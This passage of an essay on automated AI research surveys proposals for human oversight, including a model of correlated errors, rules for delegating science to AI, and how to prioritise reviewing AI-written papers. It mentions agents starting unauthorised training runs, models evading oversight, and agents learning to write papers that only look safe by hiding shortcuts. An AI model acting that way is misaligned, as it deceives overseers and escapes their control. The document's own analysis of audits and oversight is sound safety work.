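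AISI's November primer covers both the actions developers could take on automated research and the evidence that would help governments and the public keep track of it. AISI is concerned that research could speed up faster than people can measure what new models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. Much of the evidence would have to come from developers, so a voluntary approach works only as long as they choose to share it.

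Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) make more specific requests in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They ask companies to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. They also ask them to protect critical software from theft by people or AI systems, and to tell their home governments quickly if AI-accelerated research creates a potentially catastrophic risk.

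Some reporting is already compulsory. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that a California law requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These descriptions are useful, but a government would also need measurements to know whether a company's approach works.

### How much of the research AI should do

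Metrics can show how much research AI does, but not how much it should do. Bao and colleagues, who found that AI rarely proposes null hypotheses, built a simple model of that choice. In the model, a scientific field studies many questions, such as how much each of a thousand drugs lowers blood pressure. Most of the true effects are small. Each study produces an estimate with some error, and the field pools the estimates. Its average squared error on a question is

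error = B² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/n

Here B is a bias that pushes every study in the same direction, σ is the typical random error of one study, ρ is the correlation between the errors of different studies, and n is the number of studies. Adding more studies reduces only the last term.

The model assumes that using more AI increases n, which helps, but also increases B and ρ, because studies that use the same models, methods and data tend to have the same errors. Correlated errors can cancel out most of the benefit of speed, because n correlated studies are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, a hundred studies are worth 4.8 independent ones, and a million are worth 5. If ρ is 0.05, just ten studies are worth 6.9, which is more than a million are worth when ρ is 0.2.

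Missing null results add to the bias. The model assumes that 75% of null results stay hidden when people do the research and 85% when AI does all of it. If a drug has no effect, half of the estimates will be above zero and half below, and hiding most of the lower half makes the drug look effective. Under full automation, the average visible result rises by 0.59 times the random error of a single study. If the true effect is twice as large as that error, the average rises by only 0.05 times the error, because few studies would produce null results to hide.

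In this model, the best result comes from having AI do some of the research but not all of it. At first, a field has few studies, and AI quickly adds more. Going from two studies to four reduces the variance from random error by 25% of a single study's variance, while going from 100 to 200 reduces it by only 0.5%. The shared errors keep growing as AI does more of the research, so they eventually outweigh the benefit of extra studies. A mature field reaches that point sooner because it already has many studies.

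Bao and colleagues define net knowledge as 1 minus the average error. It is 0.56 under full automation and would be 0.76 if no null results were hidden. Better reporting of null results would also raise the best share of research for AI to do. But this comparison removes all hiding of null results, including the 75% that the model attributes to people. If AI became only as good as people at reporting null results, the distortion for a drug with no effect would fall from 0.59 to 0.48. The other shared errors would still count against full automation.

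The model is illustrative and was not fitted to data, so a laboratory cannot use it to decide whether AI should do 40% or 80% of its work. Its conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that speed is AI's only advantage. Full automation could be best if AI made each study more accurate, or if agents deliberately used different methods. The variety of reasoning models' hypotheses in the survey is some reason to doubt that more AI always makes research more alike.

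Even so, judging from the model, people could use their time well by repeating important studies with different tools and data, and by making sure null results reach other scientists. Running more studies of the same kind would not do either of these things.

### A test for delegating a task

In the mix model, people are useful because they might avoid mistakes that AI makes. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that people should keep a role even if AI becomes more accurate, less biased and more efficient than they are. In their view, one essential aim of science is for people to share a lasting understanding of the world and use it for ends they have chosen. A machine that answered every question correctly without explaining anything would not achieve this aim.

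They derive a test with two conditions. The first, human understanding, allows scientists to hand a task to AI only if their community could still explain, defend and challenge the results without relying on AI, and would not lose the skills this takes. The second, human direction, requires accountable people to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends. The public and its institutions decide the goals and uses of research, while scientists decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

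The first condition applies to the community as a whole, so no single scientist has to understand everything. But someone has to understand each part and be able to teach it to the next generation.

Nobody can see whether a scientist really chose a hypothesis or just accepted the first one that AI suggested. Heidari and Mohseni therefore rely on what others can check. They ask whether the scientist can defend the work without AI, in an examination, a talk or a reply to reviewers. They also ask whether a named person, with real authority to reject what AI proposed, has taken responsibility for each conclusion.

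Their own paper shows how hard it can be to separate human and AI contributions. Heidari wrote the thesis and first draft without AI, but discloses that the wording of the test came, with small changes, from Claude's suggestions. This fits their rules because both can defend the test. But a reader learns who contributed what only from their account, which Claude drafted from its records of the work.

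### One project, phase by phase

Suppose a hospital team wants to use old patient records to find out whether a common diabetes drug slows kidney disease. The next table applies Heidari and Mohseni's recommendations to this project.

| Phase | What AI could do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Suggest drugs and diseases to study | Choose the question, explain why it matters and read the research it rests on |
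| Choosing the method | Propose ways to compare patients who took the drug with those who didn't | Adopt a method only once they understand it well enough to judge it |
| Doing the study | Collect the records and run the analysis | Do this work without AI while they are still learning it |
| Checking the result | Rerun the analysis and correct routine errors | Understand any correction that changes the result |
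| Interpreting it | Offer alternative explanations | Form their own view first and take responsibility for the conclusion |
| Writing | Polish and expand an argument the team has worked out | Write down the argument first and defend every claim AI adds |
| Peer review | Check the statistics, code and references, or repeat the study | Judge the central argument, with a named reviewer responsible |
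| Supervision | Help trainees with work they have mastered | Decide when each trainee is ready |

Errors of the same kind can need different responses. If AI finds a mislabelled axis on a graph, it can correct the label. If it finds that someone swapped the labels for treated and untreated patients, the correction could change the study's finding from benefit to harm. The team would need to understand what went wrong before it could defend the new result.

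People can delegate more of the study itself to AI in some fields than in others. When scientists review earlier research, most of the understanding comes from putting the findings together, so AI can search for papers and screen them. An anthropologist who spends a year in a village learns through relationships with the people there, so having AI conduct the interviews would make it a different study.

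The rules for trainees would probably slow research most, because trainees would do by hand what AI could do in minutes. The experiment in which developers learned less about a new programming library when they used AI is some evidence for these rules. But Heidari and Mohseni report no trial of the whole framework, so nobody knows how much understanding it would preserve or how much time it would take. They also acknowledge that AI companies do not have to follow the scientific community's norms.

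### Findings that are verified but not understood

Even if every team followed these rules, AI could still verify findings faster than people could understand them. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for such findings:

1. A paper reporting a result found by AI says whether anyone can explain why it holds.
2. A later argument that depends on an unexplained result says so.
3. Funders pay for the work of explaining such results, and institutions give scientists credit for it.
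4. That work starts with findings that would be costly or hard to reverse if they were wrong, those that many other findings depend on, and those that affect people's choices about what to pursue.

The Riemann hypothesis shows both the value and the difficulty of these rules. So much published work depends on the hypothesis that the fourth rule would make explaining a proof of it a high priority. But the second rule would attach the same warning to every new argument that used the proof, and readers might start to ignore one they saw so often.

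In an emergency, scientists could skip the work of understanding a study and let AI conduct and interpret it. Heidari and Mohseni would allow this only if the stakes were exceptional, the people affected or their representatives had agreed to it democratically, and the scientists disclosed it. Explaining the results would then become a priority for later work. People would still decide what the research was for.

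### Lives lost to delay and trust in experts

The most serious objection to this framework is that delay can lead to deaths. If a disease kills 120,000 people a year, about 10,000 people die for each month a cure is delayed. Funders might reasonably object to paying for slower research so that scientists can understand it.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment that has worked in clinical trials before anyone can explain it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and they still use lithium this way. Under the framework, the new treatment would be labelled as not yet understood, and scientists would study it while patients received it. Heidari and Mohseni add that when people use something nobody understands, they are less able to predict or correct its failures.

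This is a good answer for treatments that already exist, but a weaker one for treatments not yet discovered. Training people and having them choose the methods could delay a discovery, and the emergency exception needs a democratic decision that may take months. Heidari and Mohseni concede that money spent explaining results that work is not available for finding new ones.

Another objection is that people already depend on experts whose work they cannot check. Most doctors could not derive the physics behind a scanner, and few scientists redo their statistical software's calculations by hand. If that is acceptable, relying on AI with a good track record might be too.

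The reply is that when the experts are human, someone in the community still understands the work and can answer questions about it. In the 1970s, computers helped prove the four-colour theorem by checking more cases than any person could, and mathematicians argued about whether to accept the proof. They came to accept it partly because people had designed the overall strategy and understood the program. An AI-written proof may have no strategy that any person understands.

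The reply is strongest when AI cannot explain its results. If AI can teach its findings to any scientist who asks, the gap in human understanding may be temporary. But scientists would still need enough skill to notice a wrong explanation, especially if they all learned from the same system. Whether relying on AI differs from relying on experts therefore depends largely on whether people keep that skill.

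### Choosing which papers to review

Even with rules about what people should understand, a reviewer still has to choose which paper to read first. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) describe a tool designed to help with that choice. They tested it on papers from FARS, an automated research system that started on 12 February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in just over 417 hours. A person working 40 hours a week during that period would have had about 36 minutes to read each one.

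AIMC shows a reviewer the whole collection in linked charts. Pal and Mueller used 103 of the papers, along with reviews and scores from an AI reviewing service. A language model extracted the criticisms from each review, and the researchers checked and categorized them. The charts show which weaknesses appear together, whether they become more or less common, and how scores differ between subjects.

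Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missing references and poor statistical checks. A reviewer could look for these problems first. But the same AI reviews supplied both the criticisms and the scores, so the link between them is weak evidence that these problems mattered most.

Another chart helps reviewers find promising papers by plotting each paper's novelty against its impact. It divides the papers into four groups, and those high on both measures are candidates for expert review. Pal and Mueller measure novelty by how rare a paper's keywords are in the collection, and they use the AI review score as the measure of impact. But a paper with rare keywords might be odd rather than original. The AI review scores also separate the papers poorly, since about 78 of the 103 fell between 5 and 6.

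AI reviewers may be unreliable. In Bao and colleagues' study, no AI judge's ratings of hypotheses correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. Pal and Mueller warn that errors in papers and reviews could compound each other. The AIMC case study shows that the tool can organise a large collection, but experts have not formally evaluated it, so it has not been shown that reviewers who use it find more errors.

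### An example with 100 papers and 20 hours

Which papers people review could matter a lot. Suppose agents produce 100 papers a week, people have 20 hours to review them, and a reviewer needs an hour per paper to find any serious errors. People can then check only 20 of the 100 papers.

The papers differ in risk and importance. A paper may be riskier because its statistics are weak or its code doesn't match its text. Heidari and Mohseni's priority rule makes a paper more important if, for instance, the company will use the result to train its next model. In this example, an error in an important paper does ten times as much harm as an error in any other.

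| Kind of paper | Number | Chance of a serious error | Expected errors | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky and important | 10 | 30% | 3 | 30 |
| Risky but less important | 30 | 30% | 9 | 9 |
| Safer but important | 20 | 5% | 1 | 10 |
| Safer and less important | 40 | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| All papers | 100 | 15% | 15 | 51 |

The next table compares four ways to choose the 20 papers. In the fourth, people check all ten papers that are both risky and important, then ten important papers that are less risky.

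| How people choose | Errors found | Harm prevented | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 10.2 | 20% |
| By risk | 6 | 19.5 | 38% |
| By importance | 2.7 | 26.7 | 52% |
| By risk and importance | 3.5 | 35 | 69% |

Choosing which papers to review by both risk and importance prevents more than three times as much harm as choosing at random. It also finds fewer errors than choosing by risk alone, so a company that judged reviewers by how many errors they found would push them towards papers where review prevents less harm.

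The result depends on labels that may be wrong. If the risk labels were unrelated to actual risk and every paper had a 15% chance of a serious error, the same choice of papers would still prevent 54% of the harm, because the importance labels would still help. But if agents learned in training to write papers that only looked safe, much as a Google model learned from a penalty to stop mentioning its shortcuts, most errors could end up in papers nobody chose to read.

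Random checks are the best protection against this. If people chose 15 papers each week by risk and importance and the other five at random from the rest, they would still prevent about 66% of the expected harm, three percentage points less than before. After ten weeks, they would have checked 50 papers at random, about 32 of them labelled as safer. One or two of those 32 should contain serious errors if the labels are right, compared with about five if the labels mean nothing. Finding five would be enough to make people suspect the labels, though more weeks of checks would make the answer clearer.

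Reading fewer papers more carefully may also be better. If people catch only half of a paper's serious errors in one hour but 90% in two, they should spend all 20 hours on the ten papers that are both risky and important, at two hours each. That would prevent 27 units of harm, compared with 17.5 if they spent one hour on each of 20 papers.

Researchers could test these choices with real reviewers. They could plant known errors in a collection of AI-written papers, as Liu and colleagues did to test an AI auditor, and randomly assign each reviewer a method for choosing what to read. This would show whether risk labels from a tool such as AIMC are good enough to justify the effort.

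### Slowing research so that oversight keeps up

Better choices help reviewers use their time well, but 80 of the 100 papers still go unread. To check them all, the company would need five times as many reviewers or one-fifth as many papers a week.

A company could also slow down selectively by holding back the ten papers that are both risky and important until someone had checked them, and letting agents build on the other 90. This would take ten of the 20 hours and delay only a tenth of the papers. But agents might build on an error in one of the other papers before anyone found it.

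A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to competitors that don't. Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the industry to slow down. The company supports a slowdown conditionally and wants others to be able to verify it. Verification would reassure each company that its rivals were slowing down too.

Inspectors could use the proposed metrics to compare how much computing power each company uses for training, experiments and its own agents. But companies could label the same work differently or leave some of it out, so inspectors would need access to the underlying records.

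Limiting computing power would not stop progress, because algorithms would keep improving. If training efficiency continued to double every 4.5 months, the same amount of computing power would achieve about six times as much after a year. An agreement meant to give people time for oversight would therefore also have to cover research on algorithms, which is much harder to observe than a data centre.

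In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that more advanced AI could bring economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases, so governments should not slow it down lightly. The think tank also objects that "pacing" AI is a vague idea that could cover many different policies. A month's delay to review one model and a ban on new training runs would have very different downsides, so an argument for the delay does not justify the ban.

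Waiting to prepare has risks too. The Institute for Progress warns that disruption from AI could provoke a political backlash and poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. A government that had already agreed on what to measure and what would justify a short delay might be less likely to adopt a sweeping ban in a crisis.

Delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to find and fix problems. Companies could test this on a small scale before governments imposed delays on the whole industry. For example, a company could randomly choose some internal projects for a compulsory week of human review, then compare the number of serious errors later found in those projects and in the rest. The comparison would also show how much the company lost by adding the week.
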